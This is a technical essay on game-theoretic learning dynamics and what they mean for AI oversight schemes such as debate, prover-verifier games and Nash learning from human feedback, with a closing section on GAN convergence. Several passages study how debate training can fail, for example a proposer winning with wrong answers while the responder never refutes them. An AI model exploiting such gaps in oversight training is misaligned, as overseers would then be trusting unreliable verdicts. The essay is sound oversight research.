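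Correlated equilibrium is stronger, though still weaker than Nash equilibrium. It requires that a player can't gain by deviating even after learning which action the draw assigned to it. Players approach it if they have low swap regret, which compares a player's total payoff with what it would have earned under the best rule of the form "whenever you played i, play j instead". These distinctions matter for oversight schemes that also train the judge or verifier, because those games are usually general-sum. In debate with a fixed judge, which is zero-sum, low ordinary regret is enough for the average policies to approach a Nash equilibrium.

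### What the current policies do meanwhile

The most widely studied no-regret methods belong to a family called follow the regularised leader. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and picks the mixture with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. One penalty gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by e^(η × payoff) after each round and then rescales. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient descent.

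Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied two such players in a zero-sum game. With very small steps and a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties.

The reason is related to the rows of zeros in the earlier sections. An action's running total grows at a rate that depends on the opponent's policy, not the player's own. The Jacobian for the totals therefore has a zero diagonal, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but not volume. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) describes a measure of total distance from the equilibrium that stays constant, which keeps the players within bounds. Because the volume can't shrink and the players stay within bounds, they have to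 keep returning close to where they have been.

Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that, with finite steps, multiplicative weights moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has almost no probability. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) stresses that this happens even if the equilibrium is fully mixed. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that the version with randomly sampled actions also ends up at the boundary in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game.

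Matching pennies shows how much the average and final policies can differ in exploitability. If both players use multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 and start at 60% heads, the standard regret bound limits the exploitability of their average policies to about 0.10 after 10,000 rounds. By then, at least one player is showing the same side of the coin almost every time, so the exploitability of their current policies is about 1 or more.

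These results concern zero-sum games. In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove a version for finite games with any number of players. They show that, with very small steps, an equilibrium can be both stable (players who start nearby stay nearby) and attracting (players who start nearby converge to it) only if it is strict. In a strict equilibrium every player has exactly one best response, so no player randomises. The proof again uses the fact that volume can't shrink. Earlier work had already shown that strict equilibria do attract these learners.

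So if a scheme's honest equilibrium requires a player to randomise, for example by checking steps at random, these learning rules won't keep the players there. Honest equilibria without randomising can also fail the test. In the small debate model from earlier, none of them is strict, because refuting lies brings no reward when nobody lies. Without forgetting, multiplicative weights with small steps brings the players to one of these equilibria, but it won't restore the skill of refuting if that skill later declines slightly.

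### No-regret methods for debate

Two papers apply regret directly to debate, which they treat as a repeated game with a fixed payoff matrix. Each action is a whole text, so the number of actions, N, is enormous. If a text is 1,000 bits long, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Multiplicative weights is impractical here because it would have to update 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities in every round. The number of rounds needed is manageable, since it grows only with the logarithm of N. For payoffs between 0 and 1, about 139,000 rounds would bring the exploitability of the averages down to 0.1.

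Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, avoid this by assuming an oracle, a procedure that returns the best response to the opponent's past play. An exact best response is not enough, since earlier work had shown that efficient methods using one still have regret that grows with √N. They need a smooth oracle, which adds a random bonus to each action before choosing the best. With one call per round, a known method, follow the perturbed leader, keeps regret to the order of √(T ln N). (It resembles fictitious play with noise added. Without the noise, an opponent who can predict a player's next move can make its regret grow in proportion to T.)

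Their new algorithm also keeps internal regret low, which is the regret for not having replaced one particular action with another throughout. Keeping it low leads towards correlated equilibrium. Over T rounds, the algorithm needs about T log T oracle calls in each round, which is more than a million when T is 139,000. Chen and colleagues note that debate is mostly zero-sum, so the simpler method would be enough. They say that every coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium, though strictly that holds for the players' separate averages and not for the joint distribution.

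The theorem assumes that an oracle call takes one unit of time, which is a large assumption. Finding the best text among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts is the hard part of training a debater, and reinforcement learning searches for it only approximately and locally. A developer with a true best-response oracle could measure exploitability directly. The theorem shows how to get from best responses to equilibrium, but the largest gap in the 2025 safety case sketch comes before that step, and is the lack of evidence that no better response exists far from the current weights.

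Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment, but it doesn't test the algorithm. They prompted GPT-3.5 to debate 100 reading-comprehension questions, without training any model. The judge picked the right answer more often when they added noise to its scores and sampled the debaters' replies at random (one-tailed p = 0.045). However, they compared three noisy variants with the control, so this result would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

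Buzaglo and colleagues observe that most texts are useless as arguments, so they assume a hidden set of r good actions, each with a higher payoff than every action outside the set, whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm starts from a small set of candidates, repeatedly adds best responses to it, and runs a swap-regret method on the expanded set. Swap regret is then of order √(T r³ log r), which doesn't depend on N, and ordinary regret is of order √(T log N) whether or not a hidden set exists.

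Because of the cubic term, the swap-regret bound for 1,000 good arguments is uninformative until about 7 billion rounds have passed, ignoring constants. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their dominance condition may be restrictive and that nobody has yet built a version for large language models. The condition seems too strong for debate, because a good argument against one opening statement may be irrelevant to another.

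Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object to the set-up of both papers. With a fixed payoff matrix, the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides, and both papers take it for granted that the equilibrium answer is correct. In their own model, a new question arrives each round, the debaters see a single verdict, and what counts is the number of wrong answers. A proposer states an answer and a responder tries to refute it. They define the responder's regret as its losses minus the rounds in which the proposer was right and could not be refuted. They then prove that

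wrong answers ≤ proposer's regret + responder's regret.

Unlike the result for averages, this inequality counts the answers the debaters actually gave during training. But it helps only if both regrets are small, which is impossible in one of the paper's examples. In that example, debaters that minimise their worst-case regret may still get half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

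Another example shows that a proposer can win debates with wrong answers. It loses at most 1.5 debates on average over the whole run, yet has a one-in-four chance of giving the wrong answer every time. The responder could refute the wrong answers but never does. If only its worst-case losses count, it has no reason to, because a proposer that is always right would beat it in every round anyway.

### What deploying the average would take

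A developer could deploy the average instead of the last network by storing checkpoints throughout training and drawing one at random for each question. That checkpoint must handle the entire debate, because the average is a mixture of complete policies. Redrawing before every message would produce a different policy, which might open with one checkpoint's claim and defend it with another's arguments.

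Averaging the checkpoints' weights into a single network takes fewer resources than keeping the mixture, but it generally produces a different policy, which the regret theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a policy's probability of heads is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and two checkpoints have w = 0 and w = 4, giving probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. An equal mixture of the two shows heads 74% of the time, while the network with the average weight, w = 2, shows heads 88% of the time. The difference can be far larger in real networks, because two networks may compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights can destroy that function.

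The mixture's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for a single question, because it limits the expected gain of an opponent who doesn't know which checkpoint it faces. Once a checkpoint is drawn, the user relies on one old policy, which may be highly exploitable. A mixture that errs 1% of the time might consist of checkpoints that each err on 1% of questions, or of 99 reliable checkpoints and one that is always wrong. In the second case, a user who asks a single high-stakes question has a 1% chance of getting the bad checkpoint, and safety tests on the other 99 would not reveal it.

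Taking a majority vote over many checkpoints removes most of the randomness that comes from drawing a single one. A large vote goes wrong only on questions where about half or more of the checkpoints are wrong. If the mixture errs 1% of the time, such questions make up at most about 2% of the total, but the vote will almost certainly get them wrong.

Research on language models has the same gap between theorem and deployment. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a kind of self-play in which a model learns to distinguish expert answers from its previous version's answers. They treat it as a zero-sum game between the model and a reward function, and say in the abstract that it converges to the equilibrium. Their theorem bounds the exploitability of the average policy and average reward after K iterations by a constant divided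 by √K, but the algorithm returns the last policy.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, saying that a guarantee for the last iterate would need stronger assumptions about the game or the optimisation. The number of iterations also matters, and their main experiments run only three, over which √K grows from 1 to 1.7. Their models' benchmark scores mostly rise over those iterations, which is evidence of better answers but not of equilibrium. Guarantees for the last iterate do exist for some zero-sum games, but they require different update rules, such as optimistic gradient descent.

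## Choose an update rule that reduces cycling

In the game xy, simultaneous gradient steps move the players around the equilibrium and slightly away from it. Most remedies add a component to the update that points towards the equilibrium. They differ in how much computation this component requires, and some also change where the players settle.

### Looking one step ahead

The oldest remedy is extragradient, which Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, trace to Korpelevich (1976). The players take a trial step and compute their gradients at the trial point w′. They then go back to where they were and apply those gradients there:

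w′ = w − ηξ(w),  w ← w − ηξ(w′).

Each player therefore responds to where its opponent is about to be. In xy, the full step works out as

x ← x − ηy − η²x,  y ← y + ηx − η²y.

The last term in each update pulls that player's variable towards zero. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, this factor is 1 − 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.9901, so after 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.007 times its starting value, whereas plain steps would have increased it 145-fold.

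The pull is weak because it is proportional to η². At η = 0.1, reducing the distance to the equilibrium a thousandfold takes about 1,390 steps. Extragradient converges on xy for any η below 1, and at the best η, about 0.71, the same reduction takes 48 steps. In a larger game, the fastest rotation limits η, which has to stay below 1/ω for a plane in which the dynamics rotate at speed ω without any pull toward the equilibrium.

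A developer can also lengthen only the trial step. With a trial step of size 1 and η still at 0.1, reducing the distance to equilibrium on xy a thousandfold takes about 70 steps. Fasoulakis and colleagues study a version of multiplicative weights in which the trial step is so large that each player nearly best-responds to the other's current policy, while the real update is small. They prove that in finite two-player zero-sum games, exploitability falls geometrically until the players reach an approximate equilibrium, and then falls to zero if the equilibrium is unique. The rate depends on the game. They also prove that this method does not have low regret, so the last iterate can converge to equilibrium without a no-regret method.

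Extragradient costs two gradient computations per step. The optimistic gradient method avoids the second one by reusing the previous gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η[2ξ(wₜ) − ξ(wₜ₋₁)].

The bracket is the current gradient plus its latest change, a forecast of the next gradient. Popov described the method in 1980, and Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues applied it to GANs in 2018. On xy with η = 0.1, it reduces the distance to the equilibrium to about 0.006 of its starting value in 1,000 steps, slightly better than extragradient with half the computation. However, the players must store their last gradient, and η must stay below about 0.58.

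### Using the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian

Symplectic gradient adjustment, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, computes the inward component directly. It replaces the gradient field ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ,

where A is the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. In xy, ξ is (y, −x) and Aᵀξ is (x, y), which points straight away from the equilibrium. Descending along it therefore leads straight in. On this game the rule is identical to extragradient with a trial step of size λ. In a potential game A is zero, so the rule leaves ordinary gradient descent alone. The price is the two Jacobian products per step mentioned earlier.

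The sign of λ matters because the wrong sign can make players converge to a point they should leave. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with losses −(ε/2)x² − xy and −(ε/2)y² + xy, where ε is small. Each player would gain by leaving the origin, and plain gradient descent does leave it. But if λ is larger than ε, the adjustment overpowers this weak push and the players converge to the origin. To prevent this, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the sign at every step by testing whether the nearby resting point seems to attract or repel the players, and whether the adjustment points towards it. They do not analyse points where S has eigenvalues of both signs. Consensus optimisation, an earlier rule by Mescheder and colleagues that uses the whole Jacobian in place of A, has a worse version of the problem, because it can converge to the maximum of a loss that both players are trying to minimise.

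In one test, Balduzzi and colleagues combined a weak pull with rotation ten times as strong. Plain gradient descent converged very slowly at a learning rate of 0.01 and diverged at 0.032, while the adjusted rule converged at both. On a zero-sum game like xy, the optimistic method was faster at its best learning rate, but the adjusted rule worked over a wider range of learning rates. They also trained a small GAN on points from 16 clusters. With simultaneous gradient descent, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later jumped between them. With the adjustment, it learned all 16. Because the data had only two dimensions and they picked the learning rates by looking at the final results, the GAN experiment is more a demonstration than a test of the method.

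### Different speeds for the two players

Another remedy is to keep the plain gradients but give the players different learning rates. If y learns much faster than x, y stays close to its best response while x barely moves. In a zero-sum game, x then descends on its worst-case loss, as the leader in a Stackelberg game should.

The first section's example, f = −½x² + 2xy − (3/2)y², shows this. After y's best response, the payoff is x²/6, and its slope is x/3. If x's learning rate is a small fraction k of y's, the smaller eigenvalue of the Jacobian is close to k/3, so x moves almost exactly as it would under gradient descent on x²/6, although the origin is still not a Nash equilibrium.

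A leader's full derivative includes a term for the follower's response, which plain gradients omit. In this term, the follower's response is multiplied by the slope of the leader's loss in the follower's weights. In a zero-sum game, this slope is minus the follower's own gradient, which is zero at a best response, so the term disappears. In a general-sum game, the term usually remains. Training a prover quickly and a verifier slowly therefore does not in general make the verifier a proper leader, though every sound prover-verifier argument in the earlier table depends on the verifier being a proper leader.

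Unequal speeds also don't make learning converge on xy. They stretch the circle into an ellipse, and finite steps still drift outwards, because y has no finite best response unless x is zero. Unequal speeds help a lot, however, if y has a small penalty of 0.05y². At equal speeds, the learning rate has to be below 0.1 for learning to converge. If x learns 400 times more slowly than y, the rotation disappears, and y's learning rate can go up to 40 while x's limit stays at 0.1.

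Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the two networks in a GAN learn at different speeds. Balduzzi and colleagues expect this method to scale badly with the number of players, presumably because each new player would need a speed well separated from all the others.

### Staying near a reference policy

Penalising each player for moving away from a fixed reference adds curvature that the original game lacks. With a penalty of (α/2)|w − w_ref|², every eigenvalue of the Jacobian gains α in its real part, which is why the small penalties on xy earlier made it converge. Magnetic mirror descent applies the idea to policies. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, take it from work by Sokota and colleagues in 2022. Each player's next policy is the π that minimises

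⟨ξ(πₖ), π⟩ + αB(π, π_ref) + (1/η)B(π, πₖ).

The first term lowers the player's loss against its current opponent. B measures how different two policies are, so the second term keeps the player's policy close to the reference and the third keeps the step small. A common choice for B is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over actions sampled from π. If L bounds how fast the gradients change and η is at most α/L², each step divides the players' divergence from their resting point by at least 1 + ηα.

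That resting point is the equilibrium of the penalised game, which can be far from the equilibrium of the original game. Suppose two models each answer A or B, and a judge prefers A to B in 60% of comparisons. In the original game, the equilibrium is for both models to answer A every time. With a KL penalty of strength α, they settle where the odds of A are the reference odds multiplied by e^(0.1/α). If the reference policy chooses A 10% of the time and α is 0.1, they choose A only 23% of the time. A model that always answered A would beat this policy in 58% of comparisons.

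With α = 0.01, the players would answer A 99.96% of the time. But the largest step the theorem allows is also proportional to α, so dividing α by 10 multiplies the number of steps by about 100. The alternative is to solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and repeat. In the example with α = 0.1, each move of the reference multiplies the odds of A by e, and ten moves also reach 99.96%. By the theorem's bound, this takes roughly a tenth as many steps as using α = 0.01. Researchers trained strong agents for the board game Stratego on the same principle.

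The reference policy has to move slowly. If it moved to the current policy at every step, the second and third terms would merge into one, and the players would take ordinary, slightly shorter steps that cycle as before. A developer therefore has to nearly finish each penalised game before starting the next, and keep a copy of the reference network in memory.

| Rule | Work per step | Steps for a thousandfold reduction on xy, η = 0.1 |
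|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient descent | One gradient | Never |
| Extragradient | Two gradients | 1,390 |
| Extragradient with a trial step of 1 | Two gradients | 70 |
| Optimistic gradient | One gradient, plus storage for the last one | 1,360 |
| Symplectic adjustment, λ = 1 | One gradient and about two extra rounds of backpropagation | 70 |
| Different speeds | One gradient | Never |
| Penalty with α = 0.1 | One gradient, plus storage for the reference | Never if the reference stays fixed away from the equilibrium; otherwise three moves of the reference, each after a nearly complete run |

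### Games in which these rules fail

The guarantees for extragradient and optimistic gradient cover monotone games, in which S has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. Convex-concave zero-sum games are monotone, but games over network weights generally aren't.

Outside the class, looking ahead can drive players away from an equilibrium faster. An extragradient step multiplies the component of the displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ + η²λ². When λ is negative, this is larger than the factor for a plain gradient step, 1 − ηλ. In the earlier game where both players left a Nash equilibrium along the line x = −y, their distance from it grew by 10% per step with plain gradients and would grow by 11% with extragradient.

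Extragradient would also fail to converge to the equilibrium in the two linear-quadratic games where policy gradient moved away from it. The first game has negative real eigenvalues. The second has the pair −0.01 ± 0.08i, whose rotation gives extragradient some inward pull, but at the step size used in that experiment the outward push is about 60 times stronger.

These rules can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, because they stop wherever the gradients are zero. In f = −½x² + 2xy − (3/2)y², extragradient and plain descent both converge to the origin, which is not an equilibrium. Extragradient and optimistic methods also fail in Letcher's ring game. Fasoulakis and colleagues list positive results for some non-convex problems and a few kinds of general-sum game, but call the overall picture less clear.

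### How quickly the last policy can reach equilibrium

For finite two-player zero-sum games over mixtures of policies, the remaining question is how fast the players converge, which depends mainly on what they observe. In the easiest case, each player learns what each of its actions would have earned on average against the opponent's current policy. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploitability can then fall as 1/t after t rounds. Fasoulakis and colleagues, however, give 1/√t as the best rate known to hold in every such game. The 1/√t rate probably describes extragradient and optimistic gradient themselves, while 1/t requires modified versions.

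Some methods also converge geometrically, but the rate depends on the game and can be very slow. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies regret matching, in which a player chooses actions in proportion to its accumulated regret for not playing them. The strongest poker programs use this family of methods, although some standard versions fail to converge in the last iterate even on a game with three actions per player. Li and Huang prove that an extragradient version converges to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is geometric under a condition on the step size that held in all 184 random games where they could test it.

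Their method also provides a measure of progress that takes little compute. Near such an equilibrium, the squared regrets grow each round by an amount proportional to the square of exploitability. In two small poker games, a similar quantity tracked exploitability with correlations above 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, so a developer could run the compute-intensive best-response calculation far less often.

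In the hardest case, each player sees only the payoff of the action it played. The average policies can still approach equilibrium at the rate t^(−1/2), but *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last iterate cannot converge faster than t^(−1/4) with high probability, or t^(−1/3) in expectation.

The proof uses two games with two actions per player. The games differ by a small amount ε, and so does the minimiser's correct policy. In both games, the maximiser's equilibrium policy is to mix evenly, which makes the minimiser's two actions equally good. The closer the maximiser gets to equilibrium, the less the minimiser can learn about which game they are playing. When the maximiser is a distance δ from the even mix, each round gives the minimiser information of order (δε)². Telling the games apart takes a total of about 1, so t rounds are enough when t(δε)²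 ≈ 1. If δ stayed large, the minimiser could detect an ε of about t^(−1/2). But the last iterate converges only if δ shrinks too. With δ about as small as ε, the condition becomes tε⁴ ≈ 1, and the smallest detectable ε is about t^(−1/4).

Fiegel and colleagues offered two methods with this rate, but one required players to coordinate their exploration and the other worked only near a final round chosen in advance. In April, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Their method uses a penalty, −Σ log π(a), that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. This keeps every action in use, and the penalty's weight fades over time. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang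 and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same rate when players choose from general convex sets, but it assumes that each player sees the payoff of its whole mixed policy rather than that of one sampled action.

Players who also see each other's actions can do much better, because they can estimate every entry in the payoff table. They still have to explore, because measuring how exploitable a policy is requires trying the best responses to it, which may themselves be bad policies. Hait and colleagues nonetheless achieve a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability.

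| What each player observes | Exploitability of the last iterate | Rounds to reach 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| The average payoff of every action | t^(−1) | 10² |
| The payoff of the action played, and the opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Only the payoff of the action played, in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| Only the payoff of the action played, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |

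The ignored constants grow with the number of actions, d. Zhang (2026) works them out in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*. The log-barrier method needs about d⁸/ε⁴ rounds to reach exploitability ε, or 10¹⁶ rounds for ten actions and ε = 0.01. With observed actions, the method of Hait and colleagues needs about d⁴/ε², or 10⁸. Zhang's method, published in September, needs about d/ε², or 10⁵, and no method can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors.

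A developer who trains both debaters can record everything they write, so the faster rate is the relevant one for debate. But these theorems treat each text as a separate action, unrelated to the others, and with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, even d/ε² is too large to be feasible. Training could realistically succeed only if the networks generalise from one argument to similar ones, which the theorems don't model.

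### Preference games between language models

Most research on last-iterate convergence for language models concerns preference games, in which two models answer the same prompt and a preference model gives the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. Each model's payoff is its win rate, so the game is constant-sum, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

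Ordinary training from human feedback gives each answer a single score, which assumes that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most also prefer A to C. Majorities in a diverse population can violate this. In 2023 Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the assumption. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers first fit a preference model to people's comparisons and then search for the equilibrium of a regularised version of the game this model defines.

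Several later methods work without a fixed reference and cycle. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMAL* that two of them, iterative IPO and SPPO, are forms of multiplicative weights, so only their average policies converge. Of the methods they tested on a preference game with three answers, only their own had a last iterate that reached the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues show the same problem in plain mirror descent, which circles the equilibrium, and in standard deep reinforcement learning, which converges poorly even in three-card Kuhn poker. Both demonstrations use tiny games, so they don't show how often language models cycle in practice.

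Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, converges in the last iterate. It trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, but computing that blend exactly over all possible answers is intractable. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) simplifies this by sampling from the current policy alone. Both methods converge to the equilibrium policy of the regularised game, which may lose more than half its comparisons against some opponent, as the 23% policy did above.

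Both Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues correct this by moving the reference each time the regularised game is solved. Liu and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from an equilibrium to the current policy never increases and that the last iterate converges. They assume exact updates and an equilibrium that gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce. The second assumption is hard to believe for language models, because they can produce many nonsensical answers and an equilibrium policy gives no probability to an answer that loses to it more than half the time. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves geometric convergence without a penalty, again for games with such an equilibrium. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies the optimistic method instead.

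Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 iterations, and their method won more than half its comparisons against each alternative they tried. This is evidence that their method trains better, but not that it reached an equilibrium. The number of iterations was also small compared with their theorem's bound, which, with a penalty of 0.1, guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the divergence only after about 700 exact updates, all before the reference first changes.

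Even an exact equilibrium would be one only for the game that the developers' comparisons describe. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that training must seek out opponents that reveal where the players have learned the preferences badly, and notes that results on learning such games from fresh comparisons are still scarce.

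## Recognise failed convergence: the record of generative adversarial networks

Since 2014, researchers have trained many GANs and closely studied how the two networks learn against each other. Training often failed to converge, yet many of the resulting generators were useful. Both facts can help anyone judging a debate training run by how it looks.

### The 2014 convergence argument

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

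V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image and E stands for an average.

Write p_data for the distribution of real images and p_g for that of the generator's images. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the data distribution and the generator's distribution p_g and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore minimises V by matching the data distribution exactly, and D* is then one half everywhere. Because V is convex in p_g, small downhill steps on p_g reach this solution, provided the discriminator returns to its optimum after each step.

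The proof updates the distribution p_g directly, whereas training updates a network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a network introduces several critical points, but justify using networks by how well they perform in practice. In their experiments the discriminator also took only one step for each generator step, too few to reach its optimum. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the game converges if both players can update their policies directly as functions. Nobody has proved convergence for networks in general without that condition. The September 2026 survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* still describes the usual stabilising techniques as practical methods, "not exact saddle solvers".

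### A GAN with two parameters

The Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduced, is about as small as a GAN can be. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives a number x the score ψx, where a high score means "fake". With the standard loss, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

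L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0),  f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The gradient of the generator's loss is ψf′(ψθ), and that of the discriminator's loss is −θf′(ψθ). Both are zero only at θ = ψ = 0, which is the equilibrium. Since f′(0) = ½, the Jacobian there is

J = [0, ½; −½, 0].

Its eigenvalues satisfy λ² + ¼ = 0, so they are ±½i. The motion is therefore pure rotation, as in the game xy but at half the speed.

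With very small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the players circle the equilibrium forever. If they update simultaneously with step size η = 0.1, one circuit near the equilibrium takes about 126 steps, and their distance from the equilibrium grows about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps. If they take turns, they settle into a steady cycle. Giving the discriminator several steps for each generator step doesn't stop the cycling.

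Suppose the generator starts at the correct value, θ = 0, but the discriminator starts at ψ = 1. The discriminator's gradient contains the factor θ, so it is zero and nothing corrects the discriminator's slope. The generator's gradient is ½, and its first step takes it to −0.05. About 27 steps later it is roughly 1 away from the data. The small debate model had the same weakness, because skill at refuting lies earned no reward when nobody lied.

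Mescheder and colleagues argue that this also happens with photographs, which occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. When the generator's images lie on that surface, training does not penalise the discriminator for having a slope at right angles to it, and that slope pushes the images off the surface. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that plain GAN training converges near an equilibrium, but mainly for data that spread through the whole space.

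A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for having a slope. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength. It adds γ to the discriminator's own entry in the Jacobian:

J = [0, ½; −½, γ],  λ = γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1).

| γ | Eigenvalues | Limit on η | Long-run change in distance per step, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | No η works | +0.12% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.50i | 0.4 | −0.38% |
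| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0.43i | 2 | −2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | −5% |
| 2 | 1.87 and 0.13 | 1.07 | −1.3% |

As γ rises from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues gain a positive real part and lose their imaginary part, until the rotation stops. Above 1, one eigenvalue shrinks towards zero and convergence slows again, because the penalty now limits how well the discriminator can correct the generator.

Mescheder and colleagues propose two versions of the penalty for full-sized GANs. R1 penalises the discriminator's slope at real images, and R2 at generated ones. They prove that either makes training converge if the players start close enough to an equilibrium and take small enough steps. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. In their tests on large sets of photographs, generators trained without a penalty soon produced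 only a few kinds of image, while training with R1 was stable.

Convergence depends on the form of the penalty. WGAN-GP, a popular design whose penalty pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN. People had still used it successfully, and Mescheder and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

### Points where real GANs stopped

In 2017, better-chosen learning rates seemed like they might bring real GANs to an equilibrium. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gave each network its own learning rate and proved convergence under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that the discriminator settles whenever the generator is held fixed, and that the generator settles when the discriminator keeps up with it. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because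 it has no best discriminator unless θ is zero, and separate learning rates didn't help it converge.

Heusel et al. (2017) trained DCGAN, a standard image GAN, eight times per setting on four sets of images. On faces and on bedrooms, every run that used a single learning rate for both networks eventually diverged. To compare image quality, they introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a trained image classifier to extract features from real and generated images and measures how far apart the two sets of features are. A lower FID is better. Using a separate learning rate for each network improved the best FID from 21.4 to 12.5 on faces and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedrooms, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

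These results are better evidence for tuning two learning rates than for the theorem. The generator is the slow player in the proof, but its learning rate was 50 times the discriminator's in the run on faces. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one network disturbs the other, which is true but makes the theorem hard to test.

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues examined the points that training reached. They trained GANs with two common losses on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images, and numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves. For the images, they reported results with ExtraAdam, which combines Adam with an extragradient step, and followed the advice to choose the generator's and discriminator's learning rates separately.

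"A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks" tested for rotation by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradient field and a straight line in weight space, drawn through the initial weights and the best weights found in training. If the players are simply drawn to the best weights, the cosine changes sign as the line passes them. If the players circle, the cosine stays near zero except for a bump close to the best weights. Every GAN tested had the bump. The Jacobian also had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so the rotation in the Dirac-GAN does occur in real networks.

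Berard and colleagues next computed the curvature of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters. In every case the generator was at a saddle point of its loss and could have improved while the discriminator stayed fixed. The discriminator could also have improved alone when the standard loss was used on CIFAR-10. None of these points was therefore a local Nash equilibrium, although the generators scored well.

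The finding about Nash equilibria is solid, since one clearly negative eigenvalue in a player's own block is enough to show that a point is not a Nash equilibrium. Their conclusion that most of the points attract the players is less certain, because they computed only the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian and may have missed small ones with negative real parts. One model was unstable even by the eigenvalues they computed, and its images were about as good as the others'.

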